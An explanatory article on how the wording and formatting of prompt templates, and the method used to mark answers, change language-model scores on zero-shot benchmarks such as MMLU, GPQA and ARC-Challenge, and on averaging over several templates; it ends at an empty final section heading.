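# Averaging over prompt templates in zero-shot benchmarks of language models

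## Templates, questions and scores in a zero-shot test

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that evaluators use to compare models. Each model's score is usually the percentage of questions it got right.

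To put a test question to a model, the evaluator inserts it into a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot that takes each question in turn. The template labels the answer options, marks where the answer goes, and may include an instruction. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines it in much the same way, as a string with placeholders for the test items. The prompt is the whole text that the model receives, which is the template with one question filled in.

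In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt also contains a few solved examples, called "shots". In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ran OpenAI's GPT-3 both ways on the test that the paper introduced. The largest version scored 43.9 per cent with solved examples and about 37.7 per cent without them. Solved examples also show the expected form of an answer, which a zero-shot prompt can convey only through the wording of its template.

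Benchmarks use both few-shot and zero-shot prompts. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses results for 4,272 models, all obtained with prompts that contain five solved examples. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks commercial models, prescribes zero-shot instructions in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, reasoning that these suit models trained to follow instructions in a chat.

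### One question under three templates

Take an invented question in the style of a school mathematics test. How many whole numbers are there from 30 to 90, counting 30 and 90 themselves? The options are 59, 60, 61 and 62, and the right answer is 61, option C. Under a bare template the prompt looks like this:

```
Question: How many whole numbers are there from 30 to 90,
counting 30 and 90 themselves?
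A. 59
B. 60
C. 61
D. 62
Answer:
```

A letter-only template adds an instruction about the form of the reply:

```
Here is a multiple-choice question. Reply with the letter
of the correct option and nothing else.

How many whole numbers are there from 30 to 90,
counting 30 and 90 themselves?
A. 59
B. 60
C. 61
D. 62
```

A reason-first template leaves room for working:

```
Here is a multiple-choice question. Work it out step by step.
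Then finish with a line of the form "Answer: X", where X is
the letter of your choice.
```

How many whole numbers are there from 30 to 90,
counting 30 and 90 themselves?
A. 59
B. 60
C. 61
D. 62
```

Prompts similar to all three templates are in use. Hendrycks and colleagues use prompts close to the bare template, with a line naming the subject, the question and its options, and "Answer: " at the end. The *GPQA* documentation page for Inspect, a widely used open-source evaluation framework, shows a letter-only prompt that requires the whole reply to be "ANSWER:" and a letter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, uses reason-first prompts for several science and mathematics tests. In these, the model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before its final answer.

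The letter-only and reason-first templates differ in more than phrasing. Subtracting 30 from 90 gives 60, which is option B, but the correct answer is one more. A model that must reply with a single letter can't correct this mistake in writing, unless it is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it replies. A gap in scores between these two templates therefore partly reflects whether the model could write out its reasoning. In most of what follows, prompt sensitivity means how much a model's results change between templates that make the same request.

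Prompt templates can look almost interchangeable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) list twelve that they used for multiple-choice tests. Some label the options "A)" or "[A]", others "1." or "Option 1:". Some end with an open "Response:" or "I select:", while others prescribe a sentence for the answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". The questions and options stay the same.

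### From the filled-in prompt to the accuracy

Suppose the evaluator picks the reason-first template. A script puts the question into the slot and sends the prompt to the model, which might write, "90 minus 30 is 60. That counts the steps between the numbers, so there is one more number than that, 61. Answer: C". The script searches this text for the prescribed last line, finds the letter C, and records a 1 because it matches the answer key. It records a 0 if the letter is wrong, or if the model ends with "so there are 61 numbers" and leaves out the last line, because the script then has no letter to compare. Epoch AI applies this rule to one of its science tests, giving no points to a response without the prescribed "Answer: {LETTER}".

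The script repeats this for every question, and the accuracy is the mean of the marks. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, have a notation for this that makes the role of the template visible. They write Y(i, j) for the mark that a model gets on question j under template i. With J questions, the accuracy under template i is

S(i) = (Y(i, 1) + Y(i, 2) + … + Y(i, J)) / J

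If the model in the example gets 300 of 500 questions right with template i, its accuracy for that template is 60 per cent. Published scores usually omit the index i.

Answer extraction uses fixed rules to find the final answer in a written response, as the script did here. Log-likelihood scoring needs no written response. The evaluator treats the option with the highest probability directly after the prompt as the model's answer, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with the tokens A, B, C and D. An LLM judge is a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers match. The choice of method is partly tied to the template, since log-likelihood scoring gives the model no chance to reason in writing. It also affects how much scores vary between templates.

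A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, a variation called run-to-run noise. Evaluators control it with the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the setting Hua and colleagues used, the model always chooses the most probable token. Artificial Analysis uses zero for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. To reduce this noise, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on its smaller tests and reports the mean.

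### The tests that recur

Seven tests come up again and again in research on templates:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice questions on grade-school science.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level, of which the 198 hardest form the subset GPQA Diamond.
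- MATH is a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, with free-form answers such as a number or a formula.
- GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems.
- BIG-bench Hard is a selection from the larger BIG-bench collection, limited to tasks on which earlier models scored below the average person.
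- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

GPQA is the hardest of the multiple-choice tests for people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field score 65 per cent on it, while skilled non-experts score only 34 per cent, even after half an hour or more with free access to the web.

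None of the seven tests separates the strongest models of late 2026 very well. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking, dropped AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Version 5.0.1 includes none of the seven. They remain the standard material for studies of prompt wording because they are cheap to run and easy to mark. The tests that replaced them also need templates, so they have the same measurement problem.

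### The standard error of an accuracy

An accuracy of 60 per cent on 500 questions depends on which 500 questions the test's makers happened to choose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a large, unseen population of similar ones. Another draw would have given a slightly different accuracy, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. For marks of 1 and 0 it is

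SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. With p = 0.6 and n = 500 this gives √(0.24 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers the true value about 95 per cent of the time, so the measured 60 per cent is compatible with anything from roughly 56 to 64.

The standard error is larger on smaller tests. At the same accuracy, it is about 0.4 points on the 14,079 questions of MMLU's test set, 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, and 9 points on the 30 problems of one year's two AIME papers. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so it understates the error when, for example, several of them share a reading passage.

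*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, warns that a two-point gap between two models on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise. For example, on 3,000 questions, two models that score near 60 per cent each have a standard error of 0.9 points, and the standard error of their difference is about 1.3 points if the two errors are independent.

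The formula does not include the template. The 0.4 points on MMLU describe how precisely the test estimates a model's accuracy under one wording. Adding questions makes that figure smaller but gives no information about other wordings.

### Comparing two orders with Spearman's coefficient

People who read benchmark tables mostly want to know which model is better, and for that purpose a shift that lifts every model by three points is harmless. Researchers therefore also check whether the order of the models stays the same from one template to another. The measure that Hua and colleagues use is Spearman's rank correlation. They rank K models under each of two templates, take for every model the difference d between its two ranks, and compute

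ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (K(K² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 under the bare template, and the top two swap places under the letter-only template. Two of the ranks then differ by 1 and the others by 0, so the sum of squares is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With seven models, the same swap gives 0.96. The coefficient is coarse when there are only a few models, so K matters when interpreting its value. For a set of twelve templates, Hua and colleagues average the coefficient over all 66 pairs.

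In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same coefficient to compare rankings of prompts. They keep the model fixed, rank 20 zero-shot prompts by accuracy, and compare the rankings from different random samples of questions. A low value here means that the choice of questions largely decided which prompts ranked higher, but it is not evidence about the order of models.

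### One template per test

Mizrahi and colleagues surveyed established benchmarks and found that MMLU, BIG-bench and Stanford University's broad evaluation suite HELM each use a single template per task for every model. LMENTRY, a smaller benchmark in their survey, averages scores over three templates per task. They also note that the developers of several prominent models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, published scores without disclosing the templates they used.

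Fixing one template lets everyone repeat the test and gives every model the same treatment, which is why Artificial Analysis makes consistent prompting one of its principles. But the same wording is only fair if it suits all models about equally, and this can't be checked with only one template. Each model's score also includes the effect of arbitrary choices, such as writing "Answer:" where "Response:" would have served as well.

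A case from Epoch AI shows how hard it is to trace such effects afterwards. The published accuracy of Anthropic's October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond was 65 per cent, but Epoch AI measured a mean of 55 per cent over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Both figures refer to the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. Epoch AI suspects the evaluation settings, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the prompt among the set-up choices that can affect a result. It is still unclear which setting was responsible, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

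Multi-template averaging is a proposed way to deal with this. The evaluator runs the same questions under several templates and reports the mean of the accuracies, S(1) to S(I) in the notation above, where I is the number of templates. The published score then describes the model's performance over a range of reasonable wordings, and no single wording determines it.

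## How a change of wording changes a model's answers

Averaging over templates is worth the extra computation only if the wording noticeably changes a model's answers. It often does, because a language model computes its probabilities from the exact text of the prompt, including the template. Suppose an evaluator asks the question about the whole numbers from 30 to 90 twice with the bare template, but changes "Answer:" at the end to "Response:" the second time. Most people would read both prompts as the same question, but the model computes its probabilities from different text.

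A tokenizer first converts the prompt into a sequence of tokens, and two wordings produce different sequences. Even a change of capitals or spacing can alter the tokens, because the tokenizer's rules work on exact characters. These rules also vary between models. Llama-2-7B splits the word "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*).

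The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's hidden state using information from the tokens before it, so changing one token can alter the hidden states of all later tokens, including the last one in the prompt.

From the hidden state at that last position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the model might give the correct option, C, a probability of 0.41 and option B 0.38. If it ends with "Response:", C might get 0.38 and B 0.42. The probabilities change only slightly, but log-likelihood scoring gives the first prompt a 1 and the second a 0.

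The gap between the two options is easier to follow as a margin,

m = ln(P(C) / P(B))

The model prefers C when the margin m is positive and B when it is negative. Here the new wording moved the margin from 0.08 to −0.10, a shift of about −0.18. On an easier question, where the model gives C a probability of 0.90 and B 0.05, the margin is 2.89, and the same shift leaves C far ahead. Small changes of wording therefore mostly change the model's answers to questions on which two options were already close. A template can also lower the probabilities of all four letters by the same factor, which changes none of the margins.

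In a written response, such a flip can happen at any token, and an early one can change the reasoning that follows.

### Measurements inside the models

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) traced how differences in hidden states turn into differences in probability. They used 11 small open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and combined them with 12 templates.

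Let p be the probability of the correct option and Δh the difference between the hidden states that two templates produce. A linear approximation then gives

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

The first factor on the right is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly log p reacts to a small change in the hidden state. The second is the size of the difference between the two templates' hidden states. If the product were close to zero, both templates would give the correct option nearly the same probability. In Llama3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the difference grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product still rose, as it did in all 11 models. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they examined moved pictures of the same class closer together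 through most of its layers.

This argument has gaps. A high upper limit allows a large difference in probability but doesn't guarantee one, and a linear approximation is unreliable over a distance of 70. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to equal length, whereas a distance of 70 is possible only between unscaled vectors.

They got firmer evidence by copying the hidden state from a run with one template into a run with another, at a chosen layer, and letting the model continue from there. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, log p differed between templates by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in the probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers lowered the difference to 1.66, and three quarters of the way through lowered it to 0.73. Part of this decline comes from the method, because a later copy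 leaves fewer layers in which a new difference can build up. But the difference shrank in every model, on every multiple-choice test and at every depth, so the hidden states do carry the effect of the wording to the output.

Liu and Chu also compared several kinds of edit. In most cases, typing errors, which a reader may hardly notice, displaced the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation marks. Synonyms had the smallest effect. The researchers explain that a typing error breaks a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

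Qin and colleagues looked at how the words of a question work together. They hid different combinations of words behind a mask and recorded v, the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)) of the correct answer. For two words a and b, the interaction is

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

which is what the pair contributes beyond the two words separately. The same principle extends to larger sets of words.

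In one of their examples, the model has to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, the model's choice switched from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which favours the right answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

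They repeated the analysis with 50 open models on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differ only in details such as letter case and separators. Where a new template changed the answer, about half of the sizeable interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7 per cent kept roughly the same strength. Even where the answer stayed the same, most interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half. An answer is the sum of many interactions, which can change considerably and still favour the same option, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the computation is stable. However, the method depends on prompts with masked words, which are unlike the text that models normally process.

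Qin and colleagues also combined the changes into a sensitivity score for each model. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones from the same series, and models trained to follow instructions were nearly always less sensitive than their base versions. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than models that use all their parameters for every input. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because two wordings can pass through different parts of the model. Adding solved examples to the prompt also lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example lowered it most. Zero-shot prompts have no solved examples, so the choice of template matters more in zero-shot tests.

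### Formatting, rewording and changed requests

Studies of prompt wording vary different things under the same name. Three kinds of change are worth separating:

| Kind of change | Example | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER -", or "A." becomes "[A]" | None |
| Rewording | "Please answer the following question" becomes "Please address the following question" | None, if the paraphrase is a good one |
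| Changed request | The template adds "Answer the question by replying A, B, C or D" | The model should reply in a different form, or do a different task |

Only new formatting and rewording test prompt sensitivity, since a model may react sensibly to a changed request.

Liu and Chu's 12 templates include all three kinds. Three ask for a reply of A, B, C or D, while several others end directly after the options. Without a hint about the form of the reply, a model may well begin with a word such as "The". The correct letter then has a lower probability as the next token, even if the model would go on to name the right option. Liu and Chu's figures for the differences between templates therefore probably overstate the effect of wording alone. They also found that in 9 of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did. This result may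 also overstate the effect of wording on answers, because some of the variation may come from shifts that all the options share, which change no answer.

For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, on training models to be less sensitive to wording, Sadrieh (2026) checked a public collection of templates by hand for ones that changed the task or left out information needed to answer. One template turned a sentence-completion test into topic classification. Another asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the correct answer was "other location", which a model could hardly guess without the list of categories. Sadrieh removed these templates because they would have made models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

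### The early measurement of formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words fixed and varied only the formatting. To do this systematically, they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. Its basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Further rules join several fields with a chosen spacing, or number the answer options in a chosen style, such as "(A)", "[A]" or Roman numerals. Here is one format in their notation, followed by an equivalent one:

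```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>
PASSAGE - <text> || ANSWER - <text>
```

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors and differ only in separators, spacing, capitals and numbering style. Sclar and colleagues define the spread of a set of equivalent formats as the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Running every format on every question would have taken a lot of computation, so they set a fixed budget of questions. They used half of it to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and in each search they gave more questions to the formats that looked most promising. The prompts contained one or five solved examples, always the same ones in the same order.

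The median spread was 7.5 points. On several tasks the spread was above 70 points, and the largest, 76 points, came from LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. These maxima come from many combinations of model and task, so the medians are a better guide to the usual effect. However, a spread cannot shrink as formats are added, and ten formats are a small sample of what the grammar allows.

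Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. In 14 per cent of the cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format. Mizrahi and colleagues later studied such reversals on a larger scale.

All of these models have long been superseded, and the tests were few-shot. The 76-point spread shows how much formatting alone could change a 2023 model's results in an extreme case, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect is in current models. The definition of spread and the practice of generating formats by rule have stayed relevant longer than the figures.

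### One hundred templates on MMLU

Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, on all 57 subjects of MMLU under 100 templates. They generated the templates by varying separators, spaces and similar elements, so this study also measured the effect of formatting. It was part of their work on PromptEval, a method for estimating such results with less compute.

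Within a single subject, the average spread across templates was about 10 percentage points for most models, or about 25 answers in an average subject of 247 questions. Over the whole test the spreads were small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model with every template.

Both findings can hold because a template effect has two parts. One part is the same in every subject, for example when a template makes it unclear where the answer should go. The other depends on the particular questions, especially those where the model's top answers have nearly equal scores. Averaging over 57 subjects keeps the shared part, but the subject-specific parts largely cancel because they are positive in some subjects and negative in others.

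How much of a template's effect cancels across subjects depends on whether the same templates do well in each subject. Polo and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W. They ranked the 100 templates by accuracy within each subject, and W is the variance of the templates' mean ranks divided by the variance of the ranks within one subject. Identical rankings give 1, while 57 unrelated rankings give about 1/57, or 0.02. W was below 0.3 for 13 of the 15 models, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 0.10. The highest value was 0.45, for Gemma-7B-it, and the second highest was for Mistral-7B. The best templates for both of these models contained a lot of commas, which an evaluator would have been unlikely to predict.

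The square root of W roughly estimates how much of the spread remains after averaging over subjects, because W is a ratio of variances and its square root is a ratio of standard deviations. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, √0.10 is 0.32, so a spread of 10 points in each subject would shrink to about 3 points over the whole test. For Gemma-7B-it, √0.45 is 0.67, and nearly 7 points would remain. If wording affected each subject independently, only 1.3 points would remain. This estimate treats ranks as if they were accuracies and all subjects as equally large, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

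Changes in a model's answers can also offset each other within a single test. Suppose a model gets questions 1 and 2 of four right under one template, and questions 2 and 3 under another. Its accuracy is 50 per cent both times, so the spread is zero, although the results for questions 1 and 3 have changed. Sadrieh measured this offsetting on 11 datasets with four small and mid-sized models. For each dataset, Sadrieh averaged the gap between the best and worst template on each question, then compared that average with the spread for the whole dataset. On average, the spread was 54 per cent smaller than the gap. The difference was above 70 per cent on some tests of language understanding, but only about 15 per cent on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates did badly on nearly all the questions.

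When the prompt template changes, accuracy on a broad test varies much less than the individual answers do, because the template's effects on different questions partly cancel. They have less chance to cancel on a short test in a narrow field.

### Training on many templates

Developers can also try to reduce a model's sensitivity to wording when they train it. In instruction tuning, a model learns from pairs of instructions and desired replies, and developers can present each pair under several templates so that the model does not depend on a single wording.

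In one experiment in the thesis, Sadrieh trained two small models, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on up to 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with types of task not included in the training. Each training run used one, two or three templates per dataset, an average of 5.3, or all the available ones (6.3 on average). With more templates, the average score and the score under the worst template rose, and scores for the same question varied less between templates. Most of the gain came from the first few added templates.

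The one exception was the Llama model, which did better with two templates than with three. Sadrieh attributes this to the third template, which gave poor results when the model trained on it alone. No run with a single template matched training on all the templates, and the two models had the same best template on only about 30 per cent of the datasets.

More templates also mean more training steps, but the extra steps do not explain the whole gain. In the companion paper *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (September 2026), Sadrieh and Štefánik also trained models on a single template for five passes through the data, and these still did worse than the models trained on several templates. They measured performance with Rouge-L, which scores the overlap between the model's text and the reference answer from 0 to 1. With the best way of ordering the training data, the score under the worst template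 rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 per cent of the models' performance. For the larger Llama3.1-8B, several of the multi-template methods lowered the score under the worst template.

Sadrieh and Štefánik found a possible reason in the training updates. For 57 to 64 per cent of the parameters, at least two templates produced updates in opposite directions, so an update that helps the model with one wording can partly undo what it has learned from another.

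An earlier comparison was less encouraging. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters on prompts with varied formatting and tested them on 52 tasks. Accuracy rose clearly, but its spread across ten formats fell significantly in only one model, rose in another, and did not clearly change in the other six.

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Sadrieh measured the gain over models trained on a single template. Seleznyov and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the original ones, whose prompts included two solved examples, which reduce sensitivity by themselves. Training on several templates seems to be better than training on one, but much of the sensitivity remains. Large developers train on far more varied instructions than these experiments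 did. Whether that removes more of the sensitivity is still open, since none of the fine-tuned models had more than 9 billion parameters.

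## How the marking of answers adds to the differences

Some differences between templates arise only when the evaluator marks the response. Suppose a school science test asks which material conducts electricity best, with the options A. glass, B. copper, C. rubber and D. wood. The model replies, "The answer is the second option, copper." A teacher would accept this, but the three marking methods treat it differently.

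### One reply under three marking methods

Log-likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters and doesn't use the model's written reply. A model that is about to write "The" might give that token a probability of 0.97, with 0.004 for A, 0.003 for B, and less for C and D. A is the most probable of the four letters, so the model scores 0 on the question, even though its reply would have named the correct answer, copper.

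*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an extreme case of this. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, then asked how many of a hundred readers would get the question right, with five numbers to choose from. The model, Qwen3-4B, began by answering the quoted question, giving the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers together about 5 × 10⁻¹². The scoring still produced a forecast, because it compares only the permitted answers, however improbable they are.

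Answer extraction uses the written reply. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five search patterns for multiple-choice tests. One looks for the word "answer", then a space or colon, then a letter, and in the copper reply it matches the "i" of "is". Another looks for "the answer is" and a letter, and matches the "t" of "the". The other three match nothing. The researchers therefore also send every response to a small language model and use the answer it extracts, if any.

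Without such a backup, the evaluator needs a rule for failed extractions. Epoch AI gives them no points. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) describe picking a random option as standard practice, which gives the model a one-in-four chance of a point on a four-option question. Their own method has the model write out the full text of its choice and then selects the option closest in meaning, so "copper" would be enough.

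Hua and colleagues told their LLM judge to ignore any explanation and compare only the final answer, so the copper reply should pass.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood scoring | Needs no search for an answer and gives the same result every time | Needs token probabilities, and may compare letters that the model was not going to write |
| Answer extraction | Cheap and repeatable | Misses correct answers in an unexpected form |
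| LLM judge | Accepts any wording | Costs a second model run and makes errors of its own |

### How the template affects the marking

The three methods would agree if the model simply replied "B", and the template strongly influences whether it does. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured the template's effect on MMLU scores, using log-likelihood scoring of the letters. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9 per cent with a plain prompt and 70.2 per cent when the prompt also asked it to answer only with one of the options, an instruction that contains no information about the subjects tested.

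The method can also work when the letters are improbable. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1 per cent, although an option letter was its most probable first token on only 9.5 per cent of the questions. The ranking of the four letters by probability still reflected much of the model's knowledge. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low letter probability alone how many marks a model has lost.

Log-likelihood scoring also comes in several versions. The evaluator can score the option letters or the full text of each option. Full texts need some correction for length, because each additional token lowers the total log-likelihood, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains.

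Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, with a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Whether compression seemed to help or harm the model depended on how they scored its answers. On the same 2,000 questions, compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they used the average score per token of each option's text, and by 0.8 points when they used the total. It lowered accuracy by 13.6 points when they scored the option letters instead.

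If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the space before the answer letter can be part of the prompt or part of the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that this choice changed accuracy by up to 11 points. On MMLU it also changed which of 15 models ranked first, though the margins were under a point. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 82.3 per cent to Qwen 2.5 72B's 81.9 with the space in the prompt, but 82.6 to Qwen's 83.2 with the space in the letter's token.

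The size of the error from answer extraction depends on how each model phrases its answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 open models zero-shot on 15 tests and asked for a last line of the form "Final answer: [answer]". They marked the responses both by extraction and with a large language model that agreed with human annotators 97.5 per cent of the time. The two methods agreed on 89 per cent of responses to ARC-Challenge, 73 per cent on MATH and 68 per cent on GPQA.

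The errors affected some models more than others. On the multiple-choice tests, extraction lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places, while Gemma-3 4B lost no accuracy and rose 6 places. Only 0.5 of Qwen's 23.8 points came from replies in which the script found no answer. The rest came from replies in which the script extracted text that did not match the key.

### Twelve templates, marked two ways

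Hua and colleagues asked how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from marking. They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used 12 templates for each of six benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond, OpenBookQA (elementary science), MATH, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

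The answers were marked with a conventional method and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, except on SimpleQA, which had only the judge. The conventional method was log-likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice tests, word overlap with the reference for NarrativeQA, and a symbolic checker for MATH.

The largest contrast came from Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give, to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points over the templates. With the judge, the mean was 90 per cent and the standard deviation half a point. The paper also has a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this can't be right, because twelve scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The standard deviation was also half a point with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, so it is the figure to use.

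The order of the models became steadier too. These are the average Spearman correlations between templates:

| Test | Models | Conventional marking | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | Four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On NarrativeQA the judge gave 0.87, and the paper reports two different figures for conventional marking, 0.40 and 0.59. On SimpleQA the judge gave 0.81.

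A correlation of 0.50 among four models is still low. Swapping the top two models and also the bottom two would give 0.6. With the three commercial models included, the correlation on GPQA with the judge's marking is 0.90, probably because those models are well ahead of the open ones with every template. The judge therefore made the ranking on GPQA more stable, but still not reliable for models of similar strength.

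The MATH result suggests that fixed rules can work as well as a judge. The checker simplifies expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, so it accepts different ways of writing the same number. However, the MATH prompts included solved examples, which show the model how to present its answer. Answers to a zero-shot prompt would be harder to check.

### How much of the sensitivity is an artefact

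Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. They found the same pattern in two older models. When a judge marked the answers, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due only to newer models being less sensitive to prompts.

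The comparison also changes what is marked, though. Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities the model gives each letter before it has written anything, while a judge marks a written response, which may include reasoning before the answer. The templates add to the difference, because five of the twelve prescribe a phrase such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the probabilities of the letters at that point are a poor guide to its answer.

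Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, made a closer comparison by asking for a single letter under both marking methods, which left little room for written reasoning. Gemma-7B still scored 30.2 per cent on MMLU by its first token and 50.8 per cent by its written answer, and the two methods gave different answers on 57 per cent of the questions. Mistral-7B, which usually began with the letter as instructed, scored 53.2 and 53.6 per cent.

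Wang and colleagues then introduced typing errors and swapped words in the questions. Gemma's written answers changed less often than its first-token choices, but Mistral's changed about as often. Marking the written answers thus removed much of the apparent sensitivity in Gemma, which did not start its answers with the letter, but almost none in Mistral, which did. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) recommends log-likelihood scoring partly because it should reduce the influence of the order of the options. The same experiment weakens this argument, because for three of the four models tested, first-token choices changed more than written answers when the options moved.

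Whether a test gives answer options can affect scores far more than the choice of judge. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots scored 86.9 per cent on 850 questions with answer options. Without the options, they scored between 70.2 and 71.1 per cent, depending on which of three LLM judges marked the answers. All three judges agreed on 94.7 per cent of the answers.

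A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its own prompt. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 judged which of two responses was better, under a default set of instructions and seven others. The total scores could stay close, but only 162 of 496 outcomes were the same under all eight sets. Matching a short answer to a reference is a much narrower task, and Hua and colleagues checked it against human marking. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.86 on MATH and at least 0.98 on the three multiple-choice tests, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA.

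### A stable mean and stable answers

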